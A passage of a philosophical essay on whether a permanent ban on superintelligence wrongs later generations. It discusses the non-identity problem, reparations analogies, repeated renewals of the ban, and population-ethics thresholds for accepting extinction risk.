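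Both objections are weaker against a government than against Wilma. Ministers do agree to look after the public, and a health minister who ignored everyone not yet conceived would be doing her job badly. A duty to minimize disease among whoever lives later would also count against banning a safe source of cures, though not against forgoing extra wealth.

Tess's case, however, has a real victim. If she refuses to adopt the regulations, Jack breaks his back when he would otherwise have been fine, so he can complain in the ordinary way. The woman in 2227 cannot, because without the ban she would never have lived. Hare's proposal makes good sense of a minister's duty to the public, but it does not show that breaking this duty wrongs the woman. Nor does the category "future people" add anyone else who could complain.

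### Faults in the people who choose

Two lawmakers might vote for a permanent ban for different reasons. One has studied how the ban might harm the sick and concludes with regret that superintelligence is too dangerous. The other dislikes computers and never thinks about the sick. Some philosophers, including Guy Kahane and Ben Bramble, think the wrong in non-identity cases lies in attitudes or character like the second lawmaker's. Wasserman suggests that parents wrong a disabled child if they never consider what the child's life will be like, but not if they weigh the hardships in that life against the good things with proper concern. He holds policymakers to a similar standard, suited to their role.

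On this account, a choice can wrong someone without making them worse off, which explains why the couple who sell their child seem so vile. The woman might also have a complaint against the second lawmaker. But both lawmakers voted for the same ban, and she dies of the same cancer.

Boonin separates bad motives from wrong acts. A father who gives his daughter a kidney only because he fears his wife's anger has a poor motive, and his daughter may well be hurt when she finds out, but he was still right to donate it. Boonin adds that we can always imagine a person who makes the same choice without a bad motive. Wilma might have read his book and carefully concluded that she would not be wronging Pebbles. Careful thought about slavery would not excuse Kavka's couple, which suggests that their attitude was never the main thing wrong with what they did.

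People's attitudes are a better basis for judging the debate over a ban than for judging the ban itself. Campaigners who dismiss the loss of cures fail in their duty to consider the people who would need them. But their carelessness does not make a justified ban unjust, and their compassion would not help the woman if the ban were unjustified.

### Accepting that nobody is wronged

Boonin concludes that none of these accounts succeeds and that Wilma does nothing wrong. *Rights, Virtue, and David Boonin's Defense of the Implausible Conclusion* reproduces his argument, which relies on the facts about Wilma, the comparative definition of harm, and two moral principles: an act that harms nobody wrongs nobody, and an act that wrongs nobody is not morally wrong. He knows this conclusion sounds implausible, but he thinks every way of avoiding it either fails or commits us to something more implausible,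 such as the view that it is wrong to have a blind child when any child one had would be blind.

He also tries to explain why we resist the conclusion. When people are badly off, someone has usually made them so or could have made their lives better. Non-identity cases are strange exceptions, and we find it hard to keep in mind what makes them different. *The Nonidentity Problem* casts doubt on this explanation, since philosophers who have thought about the distinction for decades still believe that Depletion is wrong.

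David Heyd goes further and thinks it makes no sense to compare how well off someone is with never having existed, so creating a child cannot harm the child, however dreadful its life. For Heyd, such choices are neither wrong nor permissible, because they fall outside ordinary morality. Some of his remarks suggest that people who control whether a child will exist owe it nothing in making that choice, even when they could have given the same child a better life.

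The difference between Boonin's and Heyd's views would matter if a government enforced a ban so brutally that some people born later had lives worse than no life at all. Boonin's argument covers only lives worth living, so he could accept that the ban had harmed these people, but Heyd could not. Both could still object on behalf of anyone who would have existed with or without the ban, including everyone alive when it began.

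Most philosophers reject both positions because they seem to excuse too much. On either one, people would escape moral criticism for a reckless policy simply because it changed when couples conceived, and Kavka's couple would have done nothing wrong to their child. Most people will sensibly give up a principle about harm before they give up the conviction that it is wrong to sell a baby into slavery.

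But giving up the principle does not settle the case of the ban. The case of the slave child shows that it is possible to wrong a person who would not otherwise have existed. But people can refrain from enslaving anyone, whereas lawmakers did not give the woman cancer, and people have never been able to provide a world without incurable disease. One can condemn Kavka's couple and still think that the woman has no personal complaint about a vote taken long before her birth.

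Boonin's view also allows a different argument for a ban. He thinks it can be wrong to let something of great value perish when one could easily save it, even if nobody is wronged, and he counts the human species as such a thing. So someone could agree with him that a ban wrongs no one who owes her existence to it, and add that risking human extinction would be wrong. The main moral objection to the ban would then be what people alive now would lose.

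### Can a ban wrong people who never exist?

If governments had allowed a safe superintelligence, a man born in 2100 might have been playing tennis at 127 thanks to its cures. Under the ban, he is never conceived. He would have benefited from the cures and the woman who dies at 80 would not, so one might think that he is the one who lost them, if anyone did.

But no such man ever exists, so nobody is ever in a position to make this complaint. It is also unclear which man the description refers to, since countless different people might have been born in 2100 and played tennis. Kumar allows that a choice can be wrong because of what it risks for people at a certain standpoint, even if nobody turns out to occupy it, but he says that in that case the choice wrongs no one. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, another contractualist, holds more directly that we owe no justification to merely possible people.

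Harman shows that such people can still matter when we decide what to do. If a government rejects the radioactive waste policy, the people whom the pollution would have made ill never exist, but the suffering they would have endured was still a good reason to reject it. She says we should consider everyone an action would harm if we performed it, whether or not they actually exist. She thinks the benefits that possible people would enjoy also give us a reason to create them, but a much weaker one. In her view, a couple who could have a happy child but choose not to fail to do something good, but they do nothing bad and need not feel guilty.

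On this view, the tennis player gives governments some reason to allow superintelligence, but the ban does not wrong him. Roberts reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. She accepts that never existing can leave a possible person worse off than he might have been, but she thinks this loss doesn't matter morally because it occurs only in a future where he never exists. A wide person-affecting view gives more weight to the benefits the tennis player would miss, but it too need not imply that he has a grievance.

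Even if merely possible people could have complaints, that would not clearly help the case against a ban. If governments allowed superintelligence, the woman who dies in 2227 and everyone else who would have been born under the ban would be merely possible people too. On the earlier figures for a constant population, about 17 times as many people would be born under the ban as without it. So if leaving people out of existence wronged them, allowing superintelligence would wrong far more people than banning it.

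## Does keeping a ban in force wrong people once they are born?

A ban lasts only if later governments keep enforcing it. Although enacting the ban helps determine who exists, refusing to lift it affects people who already exist, so the non-identity problem can't be used to defend that refusal. Keeping the ban in force might therefore wrong people born long after it was enacted, even if enacting it did not wrong them.

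### A ban from 2030 and a patient in 2160

Suppose governments permanently ban superintelligence in 2030. A woman called Nora is born early in 2130. In 2160 she develops a disease that will kill her in 2168. By then researchers know how to build superintelligence safely, and if the government lifted the ban, a cure would reach her within five years. The government decides to keep the ban. The argument that this harms her goes as follows:

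1. Without the ban of 2030, Nora would almost certainly never have existed. Her life is worth living, so enacting the ban did not make her worse off.
2. By 2160 she is alive, and no decision made then can change that.
3. If the government lifts the ban in 2160, she recovers by 2165 and may live to 150.
4. If the government keeps the ban, she dies in 2168, at 38.
5. Keeping the ban therefore makes Nora worse off than she would otherwise have been.

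This is comparative harm in the ordinary sense. The same applies to everyone alive in 2160 who would live longer if the government lifted the ban. They are in the same position as people alive today would be if governments banned superintelligence now, so the harm to living people recurs in every generation.

Nora can be glad that the founders enacted the ban and still object that the government keeps it, even though she owes her existence to it. Kavka's slave child also owes its existence to a contract, but the man who bought the child could free it at any time, and the contract does not excuse him for failing to. Nora's objection does not depend on anyone holding a vote in 2160, because governments seldom vote on whether to keep an old law but still pay the inspectors and prosecutors who enforce it.

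### The model: claims by descendants

Philosophers first made this move in debates about reparations. Some people argue that slavery did not harm the living descendants of slaves, because they would never have been born without it. Herstein (2009), in *Historic Injustice, Group Membership and Harm to Individuals*, finds this conclusion offensive but accepts that it seriously challenges descendants' claims.

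Sher's *Transgenerational Compensation* (2005) and a 2003 article by Bernard Boxill answer the non-identity objection to reparations by pointing to later wrongs. In Boxill's example, which Butt's *Inheriting rights to reparation* (2013) quotes, two slaves called Tom and Beulah win their freedom but receive no compensation. They then have a daughter, Eulah. She may owe her existence to slavery, but not to anything the government does after her conception. Because the government withholds the compensation it still owes her parents, she grows up poorer than she otherwise would have. If the government never compensates Eulah for that, it harms her own children in the same way, and so on down the generations. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a 2025 work by Ochi interprets some recent reparations practice at the International Criminal Court along these lines.

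One objection is that the money belonged to Tom and Beulah, who could have spent it on themselves, so perhaps Eulah only missed a windfall. Cohen (2009), in *Compensation for Historic Injustices*, replies that children can claim compensation for the welfare gains that the wrongdoer unjustly denied them. He bases this on parents' duty to bring their children up to some minimum level of welfare. If the government's failure to pay leaves Eulah below that level, she can claim what would have raised her to it, but no more.

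The same objection applies to Nora. No company has to develop a cure for her, so perhaps she too has only missed a windfall. A case in Winterbottom (2012), *Corrective Justice, Harm, and Reparations for Historical Injustice*, suggests otherwise. A governor is about to spare a prisoner on death row when the prisoner's enemy forces her to let the execution go ahead. The governor was free to refuse mercy, but the enemy has still harmed the prisoner and owes his family compensation. Similarly, developers' freedom not to help Nora does not excuse a government that stopped them. If a government owes its citizens a minimum like the one Cohen thinks parents owe their children, Nora could complain about dying at 38, though probably not about missing a second century of life.

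The government owed Eulah's parents compensation because slavery had wronged them, and its later failure to pay was wrong because that debt already existed. Nora's case may involve no such debt, because the founders may have been right to ban superintelligence if it was very dangerous in 2030. Her claim therefore depends on a separate duty, either to provide the cure or at least to stop blocking it once doing so is safe. If preventing a benefit wrongs nobody, the decision in 2160 harms Nora without wronging her.

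In another respect her claim is simpler. The cure would have gone directly to her, so nobody has to guess whether her parents would have spent money on her.

### When lifting the ban comes too late

Butt criticizes writers on reparations for imagining a single failure to pay, usually just after the child's conception. In his view, the wrongdoer wrongs the victim again at every moment he refuses to pay, and delay can greatly increase what he owes. Suppose a hit-and-run driver injures a woman just before she starts medical school. If he pays for her treatment within three months, she can still take up her place. He doesn't, and she ends up in a worse job, so he owes her far more than the original hospital bill.

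Butt also imagines a gambler who bets all his savings on the number 13 every birthday and always loses. Someone who owes him compensation refuses to pay for ten years, then points out that the gambler would have lost the money anyway. Butt thinks the gambler still has a claim, because the refusal continued after each lost bet.

Nora can likewise object to the government's refusal in any year when lifting the ban would have saved her. Those years depend on the lead time, the number of years between lifting the ban and a cure reaching patients. The table gives the last year in which lifting the ban would have saved each of three people born early in 2130.

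| Lead time | Dies at 9, in 2139 | Dies at 38, in 2168 | Dies at 80, in 2210 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 2134 | 2163 | 2205 |
| 20 years | None after conception | 2148 | 2190 |
| 50 years | None after conception | None after conception | 2160 |

The argument from later enforcement is therefore weakest for those who die youngest, although they seem to have the strongest complaint. With a lead time of 20 years, a government would have had to lift the ban by 2119 to save the child who dies at nine. But if it had done so, this child would almost certainly never have existed.

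The lead time depends partly on what the founders banned. A ban on superintelligence alone might leave working chip factories and many people who understand AI. Yudkowsky and Soares would also restrict computing infrastructure and research into better algorithms. After 130 years of those restrictions, the factories might be gone and nobody alive might know how to build superintelligence. If rebuilding took 50 years, lifting the ban in 2160 would not save Nora, so keeping it would not deprive her of the cure. The more completely the founders destroyed the means to build superintelligence, the fewer people a later government could harm by keeping the ban.

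A cure could also arrive very quickly after the ban ends. Bostrom warns that if hardware and algorithms keep improving during a pause, AI may advance explosively once the pause is over. In that case, keeping the ban would harm more of the people alive at the time. But he thinks such a sudden advance would be riskier than steady progress, and the added risk would give the government a better reason to keep the ban.

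Nora's case also assumes that researchers in 2160 know how to build superintelligence safely. Under a strict research ban they probably would not. The government could then honestly tell her that lifting the ban was too dangerous. She might reply that the government had spent decades preventing anyone from finding out whether that was still true. Her complaint is reasonable if some safety research could have gone ahead without much danger, but not if the research itself was the main danger.

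### Do the founders share the blame?

Herstein (2008), in *Historic Justice and the Non-Identity Problem*, argues that Sher's approach justifies reparations for the wrong reason. Descendants of slaves say that slavery harmed them, whereas Sher traces the harm to later failures to pay compensation. Similarly, the argument about Nora supports a complaint only against the government of 2160, not against the people who enacted the ban in 2030. Someone who opposes a ban today because it would wrong people in the 22nd century needs a further argument, since later governments could lift the ban.

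Herstein also objects that Sher's approach cannot explain harms that skip generations. Suppose the founders of the ban destroy all the research and equipment needed to build superintelligence, and Nora's disease later turns out to be curable only with superintelligence. No government in her lifetime refuses her anything it could have provided, so nobody is to blame under the argument from later enforcement.

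His remaining objection is that the approach cannot distinguish descendants from other people who would have gained if the government had paid the descendants' parents. A grocer, for example, might have sold more if Tom and Beulah had had more money. Boxill's account makes this problem worse because, as Winterbottom points out, it requires only that a wrong harm someone, not that it violate that person's rights. If keeping the ban in 2160 wronged AI developers, their shareholders might have a claim as well as Nora. A duty to patients would avoid this, because it would explain why losing a cure matters in a way that losing a dividend does not.

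Herstein's own solution is to argue that when a group is part of who someone is, a lasting harm to the group also harms that person, and the value of existing does not cancel out that harm. This may apply to a people that still suffers from slavery or colonization. It is much less plausible for people living under a ban, who would include almost everyone and might not think of themselves as a group. According to *Legacies of Historical Injustice*, the introduction to a special issue on the subject, Heyd argues more generally that appealing to groups does not avoid the non-identity problem.

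Kavka's example offers a better reason to blame the founders. The man who keeps the child as a slave wrongs it every day, and the couple who signed the contract seem to share responsibility because they arranged for him to do it, even though the child would not have existed without the contract. Founders who arrange for later governments to wrong people could likewise share the blame without having made those people worse off.

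How much blame the founders deserve depends on what they asked later governments to do. If they intended the ban to last only while superintelligence was dangerous, a government that keeps it for no good reason is misusing their law. Yudkowsky and Soares seem to have an eventual end in mind. Bostrom notes that they propose a treaty of unlimited duration but apparently favor building superintelligence after a very long delay, perhaps with help from genetically engineered geniuses. Founders who want the ban to continue after the danger has passed are more to blame, because they are asking later governments to refuse people like Nora without the excuse of danger. They are even more to blame if they make the ban very hard to repeal, for instance through a treaty that every major power must agree to end.

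### From one generation to the next

Duties to distant generations might also be derived from duties between generations whose lives overlap. In *The Chain of Love and Duty*, Gheaus looks to what people owe their own children for reasons to leave a sustainable world. Howarth (1992), in *Intergenerational Justice and the Chain of Obligation*, develops a detailed argument of this kind from two principles. The first is that people who are alive at the same time should have equal shares of resources if they would benefit equally from them. The second is that it is wrong to leave others unable to meet their obligations to third parties.

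Howarth imagines a society that lives on corn. Adults eat some of it and plant the rest, which grows for the next generation, while infants live on their mothers' milk. If *S*ₜ is the stock of corn that generation *t* inherits, *c*ₜ is what it eats and *n* is the rate of growth, the next generation inherits

*S*ₜ₊₁ = (1 + *n*)(*S*ₜ − *c*ₜ)

Suppose the society starts with 100 tons, corn grows by 25% between generations, and each generation needs 10 tons to have lives worth living. If every generation eats 20 tons and plants 80, the stock returns to 100 each time, so this can go on forever. The adults could instead eat about 38 tons and leave their children enough to eat 38 as well, but every later generation would then get only 10.

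The adults seem to have treated their own children fairly, and the people who get 10 tons may owe their existence to the greedy plan. However, the adults' children will eventually owe their own children an equal share, which they can provide only by eating less than 38 tons themselves. The adults have therefore wronged their children, who already exist, by making them choose between living as well as their parents did and treating the next generation fairly. The same reasoning applies however late the shortage comes, so the only fair plan is for every generation to eat 20 tons.

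Howarth's argument avoids the non-identity problem because each generation's duty is to people who are already alive. It would count against a ban that made life steadily worse. It would also count against a ban that took away medical AI people already used, since parents would then leave their children less than they had themselves.

Howarth's argument is much harder to apply to a benefit that no living generation has had. Suppose each generation of a community eats 20 tons of corn and leaves its children enough to do the same. One generation has a sealed chest of seed that might grow twice as fast, and buries it where nobody can reach it. Every generation can still eat 20 tons and leave enough for the next, so shares stay equal and nobody has to break a duty to their children. Howarth concludes that people should leave their successors a world as satisfying as the one they inherited, and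 a ban on superintelligence can meet that standard.

One could strengthen the argument by saying that parents owe their children the best medical care that people could safely develop, not just care as good as their own. Burying the chest would then wrong the corn-eaters' living children by leaving them unable to do their best for the next generation. But this assumes what the argument was meant to establish, that people have a duty to provide new benefits. Without that duty, a father whose daughter has an incurable disease has not failed in his duty to her.

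### When every generation prefers to wait

Suppose the founders have the ban expire unless an international council renews it every ten years, starting in 2040. By 2160 the council has renewed it 13 times, always with a promise to reconsider. Nora was alive for the last four renewals. If superintelligence was already safe by 2130, ending the ban at any of those four meetings would have saved her. Each council can say it voted for only one more decade, but that does not excuse refusing her without a good reason.

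Bostrom suggests that this could happen because people often give much more weight to present costs than to later ones. A government may find it sensible to launch superintelligence in ten years' time but never today, much as someone who has decided to go swimming may hesitate at the edge of the cold water. A series of governments could also keep delaying without any of them being inconsistent, if each consisted of fairly healthy people who stood to benefit from waiting.

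Safety progress would not by itself justify endless renewals. In Bostrom's basic timing model, the risk at which people should stop waiting depends on their death rate and the speed of safety progress, not on the date. If one council waits until the risk reaches that level, a later council in the same circumstances should not wait any longer. The best delay was about nine years in the earlier example, but it would be about 37 years for healthy decision-makers with a death rate of only 0.5% a year.

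Bostrom expects competition between developers or countries to prevent endless delay in most circumstances. For instance, if the leading company pauses, the pause ends when a rival catches up. He is more worried about a single dominant power or an international body with broad discretion over timing. A strictly enforced worldwide ban would stop development everywhere. He also thinks a government moratorium is more likely to become permanent if it comes from a political movement that stigmatizes superintelligence than if officials adopt it for practical reasons.

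Nora would have less reason to feel wronged if the council had told her what evidence would persuade it to lift the ban and had seriously looked for it. The council could also include patients like her among its members, since they have the least time to wait. If it did neither, it could offer her little justification for the delay beyond the fact that waiting suited its members.

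## How large is the loss if it is counted impersonally?

Many philosophers think a future can be worse even if nobody in it has a complaint, a conclusion they draw from choices that determine who exists. If they are right, a permanent ban could be a terrible loss without wronging anyone. The size of the loss depends on how one adds up lives. Some methods imply that much longer lives are worth a very high risk of extinction, while others imply that they are worth no risk.

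### Does it matter who misses out?

In *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*, Parfit (2017) compares two women. Any child Sarah conceives will have a disease that kills at 40, though the child's life will probably be well worth living. Clare will have a child like that if she conceives now, but if she waits two months she will have a different child, who will live to 80. Most people think that Sarah may have her child and that Clare ought to wait. Yet if Clare doesn't wait, she treats her child exactly as Sarah treats hers. So if Clare acts wrongly, it must be because she could have had another child who would have lived much longer, not because of what she does to the child she has.

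If superintelligence would have been safe, a ban resembles Clare's choice. On the figures used earlier, lawmakers choose a later population that lives to 80 over a different one that would have lived to 150.

Parfit's Same Number Quality Claim, his 1984 principle for Same Number Choices, favors waiting because it compares how well people live, whoever they are. Someone could accept this and still think a loss matters more when it falls on a person who would otherwise have been better off. Parfit tests that view with his Medical Programmes example.

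Two rare conditions in women can cause the same disability in their children. Doctors can treat Condition J during pregnancy. They can't treat Condition K, but it always disappears within two months, so a woman who has it can wait and then conceive a healthy child. A government can afford to test for only one of them. If it tests pregnant women for J, 1,000 children a year who would have been disabled will be born healthy. If it tests women for K before they conceive, 1,000 healthy children a year will be born instead of 1,000 different, disabled ones. Cancelling the tests for J would make particular children worse off, but cancelling the tests for K would make no child worse off, because the disabled children would not otherwise have existed and their lives are worth living.

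Parfit thinks the two programmes are equally worthwhile. He supposes that the children never learn whether anyone could have cured them. The disabled children would then be just as badly off in either case, so he thinks neither group has a stronger claim to help. He would choose testing for K if it worked in a few more cases. He calls this the No-Difference View, which holds that a bad effect matters just as much even if it is worse for nobody.

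A patient in 2027 who misses a cure because of a ban is like a child whose mother has Condition J, and the woman who dies in 2227 is like a child whose mother has Condition K. On the No-Difference View, their losses count equally if they are equally large.

Parfit's reasoning assumes that a person's claim to help depends on how badly off she is. Someone who thinks it also depends on what she herself could have had will prefer to test for J. The example makes the disagreement clear, but I doubt it could persuade anyone who already disagrees with Parfit.

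### Do most people share the No-Difference View?

Parfit originally expected most people to accept the No-Difference View, but in 2017 he wrote that this was "not yet true", at least of those who had thought about the problem. A few researchers have since asked a wider public about it.

Doolabh, Caviola and colleagues, in *Is the non-identity problem relevant to public health and policy?* (2019), surveyed 763 readers of the online magazine *Aeon*. Half had a graduate degree, and a fifth had already read about the non-identity problem. Respondents chose between two ways of preventing birth defects from the Zika virus: mosquito repellent, which would protect children who were going to exist anyway, and contraception, which would let women delay pregnancy until the danger had passed and so have different children. Repellent was chosen by 52% and contraception by 37%, and repellent's lead grew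 only slightly after the researchers explained the non-identity problem. Of the 135 people who mentioned the problem when giving their reasons, 116 said it had not influenced them.

This test was confounded, because many participants ignored the instruction that the two measures would work equally well, and many thought contraception would restrict women's freedom. Their answers about Parfit's cases are also hard to interpret. They were evenly divided on whether the 14-year-old girl did wrong, but most thought Depletion would be wrong and would *harm* future people. Someone who holds the No-Difference View can say Depletion is bad without saying that it harms anyone. So the participants may have had a non-comparative idea of harm, or they may have missed that Depletion would change which people exist. Those who had read about the problem before were slightly less likely to say Depletion harms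 people, which suggests that some of the others had missed this.

In a 2022 experiment, Kopec and Bruner had people divide money instead of asking for their opinions. *Do People See a Problem in the Non-Identity Problem?* (Nasgowitz and Soto-Mota, 2025) describes the experiment and reports a partial replication. In the ordinary "dictator game", one person receives a dollar and decides how much to give to a stranger. Kopec and Bruner added a version with eleven strangers, each matched to a different amount from nothing to a dollar. Only the stranger matched to the chosen amount received it, and the others never learned of the game. Someone who gave ten cents could therefore say that the stranger who received it could never have got more. People gave an average of 15.5 cents in this version and just over 23 cents in the ordinary one. The share who kept the whole dollar was 45% in the new version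 and 32% in the ordinary one.

This looks like evidence that people treat non-identity as an excuse, but they may have given less because there were eleven strangers and no gift could make them all equal. To separate these explanations, Nasgowitz and Soto-Mota had 823 Americans play both versions and a third, in which a random draw picked the recipient from eleven strangers after the giver had decided. Participants gave about a cent less in each of the eleven-person games than in the ordinary game, and average gifts in the two eleven-person games did not differ significantly. In participants' first decisions alone, average gifts did not differ significantly between any of the games. The only sign of an effect was that slightly fewer people split the dollar equally when their choice determined the recipient.

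The larger study is better evidence, and it suggests that Kopec and Bruner's result had little to do with identity. But all eleven strangers exist, so someone who gives ten cents leaves real people with nothing, which is quite unlike choosing a future in which other people are never born. Most participants also agreed that depleting resources harms future generations, even after reading about the non-identity problem, but their answers had no significant relation to how they had played. The public evidently doesn't dismiss losses to later people, but it is still unclear whether it thinks such losses count *equally*.

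### Counting the loss for less

Many philosophers hold what Parfit calls a Two-Tier View. They think there is some reason to avoid a loss that is worse for nobody, but less reason than if it were worse for someone. Jeff McMahan, for example, thinks that benefits to particular people weigh more than impersonal benefits, though a large enough impersonal benefit can outweigh them. If impersonal benefits count half as much, testing for Condition K is preferable only if it helps more than 2,000 children for every 1,000 whom testing for Condition J would help.

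Arrhenius (2008), in *Life Extension versus Replacement*, gives a case that supports this view. A couple can either extend their daughter's life and then have a second child whose life is short, or leave her life short and have a different second child whose life is long. Both outcomes contain the same number of people with the same lifespans. Arrhenius suspects that most people would extend the daughter's life, because then nobody ends up worse off than she could have been. But parents owe special care to the children they already have, so this judgment may apply less to lawmakers than to parents.

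Duncan Purves offers a different reason to give less weight to identity-affecting losses, reported in Lloyd's *Time discounting, consistency and special obligations* (2021). The later someone lives, the more likely she is to owe her existence to a policy and so to have some reason to be glad of it. Purves therefore thinks policymakers may discount such losses more the later they fall, as long as everyone's life is worth living. For a ban on superintelligence, this discount would soon level off, because nearly everyone born would owe her existence to the ban, perhaps within months or years.

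The impersonal loss may be large even if it is steeply discounted. Suppose a ban shortens the lives of 8 billion living people by 40 years each. Suppose also that 100 billion people are born later, and that each lives 40 years less than the person who would have existed in her place. The living lose 320 billion years, and the later shortfall is 4,000 billion years. The later shortfall is still the greater loss if each of its years counts for more than 8% as much as a year lost by the living.

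But this example assumes the same number of people are born either way. If longer lives mean fewer births, the loss may be far smaller, or even zero.

### The threshold on the total view

The simplest way to value a whole future is to add up the welfare in everyone's life. This is the total view. Let *V*(ban) be the value of the future under a permanent ban, and *V*(success) its value if governments allow superintelligence and it goes well. Assume that a catastrophe kills everyone and that the future then has a value of zero. If the probability of catastrophe is *x*, allowing superintelligence is better in expectation when

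(1 − *x*) · *V*(success) + *x* · 0 > *V*(ban)

or, rearranged, when

*x* < 1 − *V*(ban)/*V*(success)

The right-hand side is the threshold risk. Jones's formula for economic growth has the same form.

Now suppose that 8 billion people are alive at all times for the next 1,400 years, with or without superintelligence, and that each year of life is worth one unit. Under the ban people live for 80 years, so about 140 billion people live during the period, ignoring those whose lives overlap its start or end:

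140 billion × 80 = 11,200 billion life-years

With superintelligence, the same 8 billion people live throughout:

8 billion × 1,400 = 11,200 billion life-years

The totals are equal with and without the ban, so on the total view, the highest risk of extinction that longer lives alone could justify is zero. Bostrom's calculation for people already alive put it at 97%. The results differ because the total view also counts the 132 billion people who would be born under the ban but not if people lived longer.

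Superintelligence would have to improve the future in some other way to justify any risk. If it made each year of life twice as good, *V*(success) would double and the threshold would be 50%. If it supported ten times as many people, the threshold would be 90%. With both changes, it would be 95%.

Longer lives could by themselves increase the population if people kept having children. Suppose births continue at 100 million a year, the rate that keeps the population constant under the ban, and nobody dies for 1,400 years. The population would reach 148 billion by the end, and people would have lived 109,200 billion life-years in total, which puts the threshold at about 90%. So on the total view, whether ending ageing is worth a serious risk of extinction depends largely on how many children people would have afterwards, which nobody knows.

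The period might also differ in length. If humanity under a ban faced a one-in-1,000 chance of extinction each century from other causes, it would last about 100,000 years on average. If a safe superintelligence cut that chance to one in 10,000, humanity would last about a million years. With the same population and quality of life, the threshold would again be 90%.

### Fewer people with longer lives

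In the 1990s the philosopher Peter Singer used the total view to argue against ageing research. In his scenario, as described by the think tank IEET (2009), a drug slows ageing from middle age, so that people live to about 150 instead of 75. The extra years are well worth living, but people spend them in somewhat worse health, and life has lost some of its freshness. *Peter Singer on anti-aging research* (2013) explains that half as many people living twice as long could then mean less happiness overall. Singer concluded that we should "recommend against any further development" of the drug, according to *Double your life span* (2007).

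As an invented example, let each of a person's first 75 years be worth 10 units and each later year 9. One 150-year life is then worth 1,425 units, and two 75-year lives are worth 1,500. If superintelligence did nothing but replace every two 75-year lives with one 150-year life, a ban would be better on the total view even if the technology were perfectly safe.

Walker (2007), in *Superlongevity and utilitarianism*, disputes the facts, citing evidence that people are happiest, on average, in their later years. He also expects the happiest people to be the keenest to live longer. If he is right, the drug would raise total happiness. His objection concerns how happy old people are and doesn't address whether one should add up happiness in this way.

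Singer (2012), in *Do We Really Want to Live to Be 1000 Years*, is much friendlier to ageing research. He thinks even a small chance of success makes it a better bet than some areas of medicine that get far more money. As a reason to prefer fewer, longer lives, he suggests that only people who are born know what death deprives them of. This is sensible, but it gives more weight to people who exist, which the total view does not allow.

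Others doubt that one can value a life by adding up its years. *Longevity*, a philosophical article, denies that a life's value is simply a function of the good and bad experiences in it. One more beach vacation, however pleasant, does not make a normal life more valuable. If that is right, the thousandth year of a life may be worth less than the thirtieth, and the 11,200 billion life-years on each side of the comparison may not be equal in value.

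### Average and critical-level views

On the average view, the best future is the one with the highest average welfare per person. Lives of 1,400 years are then much better than lives of 80, and it doesn't matter that there are far fewer of them. If extinction again has a value of zero, the threshold is 1 − 80/1,400, or 94%.

Assigning zero to extinction is awkward here because an empty future has no average. Averaging over everyone who ever lives, including people in the past, is more natural. Suppose that 100 billion people have already lived, with an average lifetime welfare of 40 units. If a catastrophe prevents any further lives, the average stays at 40. It rises to 63 under the ban and to 141 with a successful superintelligence. These gains of 23 and 101 give a threshold of 77%.

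On a critical-level view, a new life improves the world only if its welfare exceeds some positive level, *k*. The value of a population is everyone's welfare minus *k* for each person:

*V* = (*u*₁ − *k*) + (*u*₂ − *k*) + … + (*u*ₙ − *k*)

Here *u*₁ is the lifetime welfare of one person, *u*₂ that of another, and so on. The total view is the special case in which *k* is zero. Arrhenius compares 5 billion people who live for 200 years with 10 billion who live for 100 years each, in two successive groups. Total welfare is the same, but the formula subtracts *k* 5 billion times for the longer lives and 10 billion times for the shorter ones. The value of the longer lives is therefore higher by 5 billion times *k*.

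The table gives the threshold risk on each view, starting from the case with 8 billion people at all times.

| View | Longer lives only | Longer lives, each year twice as good | Longer lives, ten times as many people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 0% | 50% | 90% |
| Critical level of 20 | 24% | 62% | 92% |
| Critical level of 40 | 49% | 75% | 95% |
| Average, counting past people | 77% | 89% | 96% |
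| Average, ignoring past people | 94% | 97% | 94% |

The views differ most when superintelligence only makes lives longer. If it also makes the population far larger, all the views imply that a very high risk is acceptable, at least when the only alternative is a permanent ban.

*Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (Tarsney and Thomas 2020) proves that the more people a choice leaves unaffected, the more closely the average view agrees with a critical-level view whose critical level is those people's average welfare. In the example, if trillions of people had already lived with an average of 40 units, the threshold on the average view would fall from 77% towards 49%. Past animals may count too. If they do, and they vastly outnumber humans and their average welfare is close to zero, the average view gives nearly the same answers as the total view, and longer lives alone justify almost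 no risk.

The critical level is also hard to choose. A couple might be able either to save their daughter, who would then have 80 good years in all, or to let her die at 41 and have a baby who would live 80 good years. Most people think they should save her. As Arrhenius points out, even a critical level equal to 40 good years favors having the baby. Saving the daughter counts for 80 − 40 = 40, while letting her die and having the baby counts for (41 − 40) + (80 − 40) = 41. The critical level must therefore be higher to favor saving her. But at a level of 80, the lives of everyone under the ban would add nothing, and at any higher level the ban would be worse than extinction. Hardly anyone who likes the idea of longer lives would accept that.

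A case in Parfit's 2017 paper separates the total and average views even more sharply. People discover how to live for a thousand years, but the treatment makes them unable to have children. Everyone takes it, and human history ends when they die. Parfit thinks this would probably be very much worse than if humanity had survived. With 8 billion people, the long lives contain 8,000 billion years. If humanity instead continued at that size for a million years, people would live a thousand times as many years in total. On the average view, though, ending history this way would be better than continuing with lives of 80 years, unless enough people or animals lived in the past to change the result.

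The case shows the risk of judging superintelligence by its benefits to the present generation. A technology could give everyone alive a thousand good years and still leave the world much worse if it prevented later generations from existing.

### Why patience is better than "never"

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom applies the total view to the settlement of our supercluster, which has ten trillion stars. If 10 billion people could live around each star, every second of delay would mean the loss of more than ten trillion possible lives. If computers could run simulated minds, the loss would be about 10²⁹ lives a second.

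Bostrom concludes from this that reducing the risk of extinction matters much more than avoiding delay. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a short delay wastes only a tiny fraction of what they could support, whereas extinction wastes all of it. If the future would last a billion years, a delay of 10 million years would lose 1% of its value, which is as much as lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would gain. Since galaxies last longer than a billion years, Bostrom says that one percentage point less risk is worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

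On the same assumption, a one-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than one in a billion. For people already alive, the break-even reduction was about 0.75 percentage points, or one in 133. Barnett would refuse to wait ten years for a one-percentage-point reduction in risk, which is reasonable if only living people count but would be a very large mistake on the total view.

The argument that favors a long wait also counts against never building superintelligence. Suppose that only superintelligence would let people settle the stars, and that without it 10 billion people would live on Earth for just as long. The value of a ban, *V*(ban), would then be one ten-trillionth of *V*(success). If the choice were between now and never, launching would be better on the total view even if it were 99.9% likely to kill everyone. Bostrom defines an existential risk as one that could wipe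 out Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". If most of that potential depends on superintelligence, a permanent ban would be an existential catastrophe, even if life under it were pleasant.

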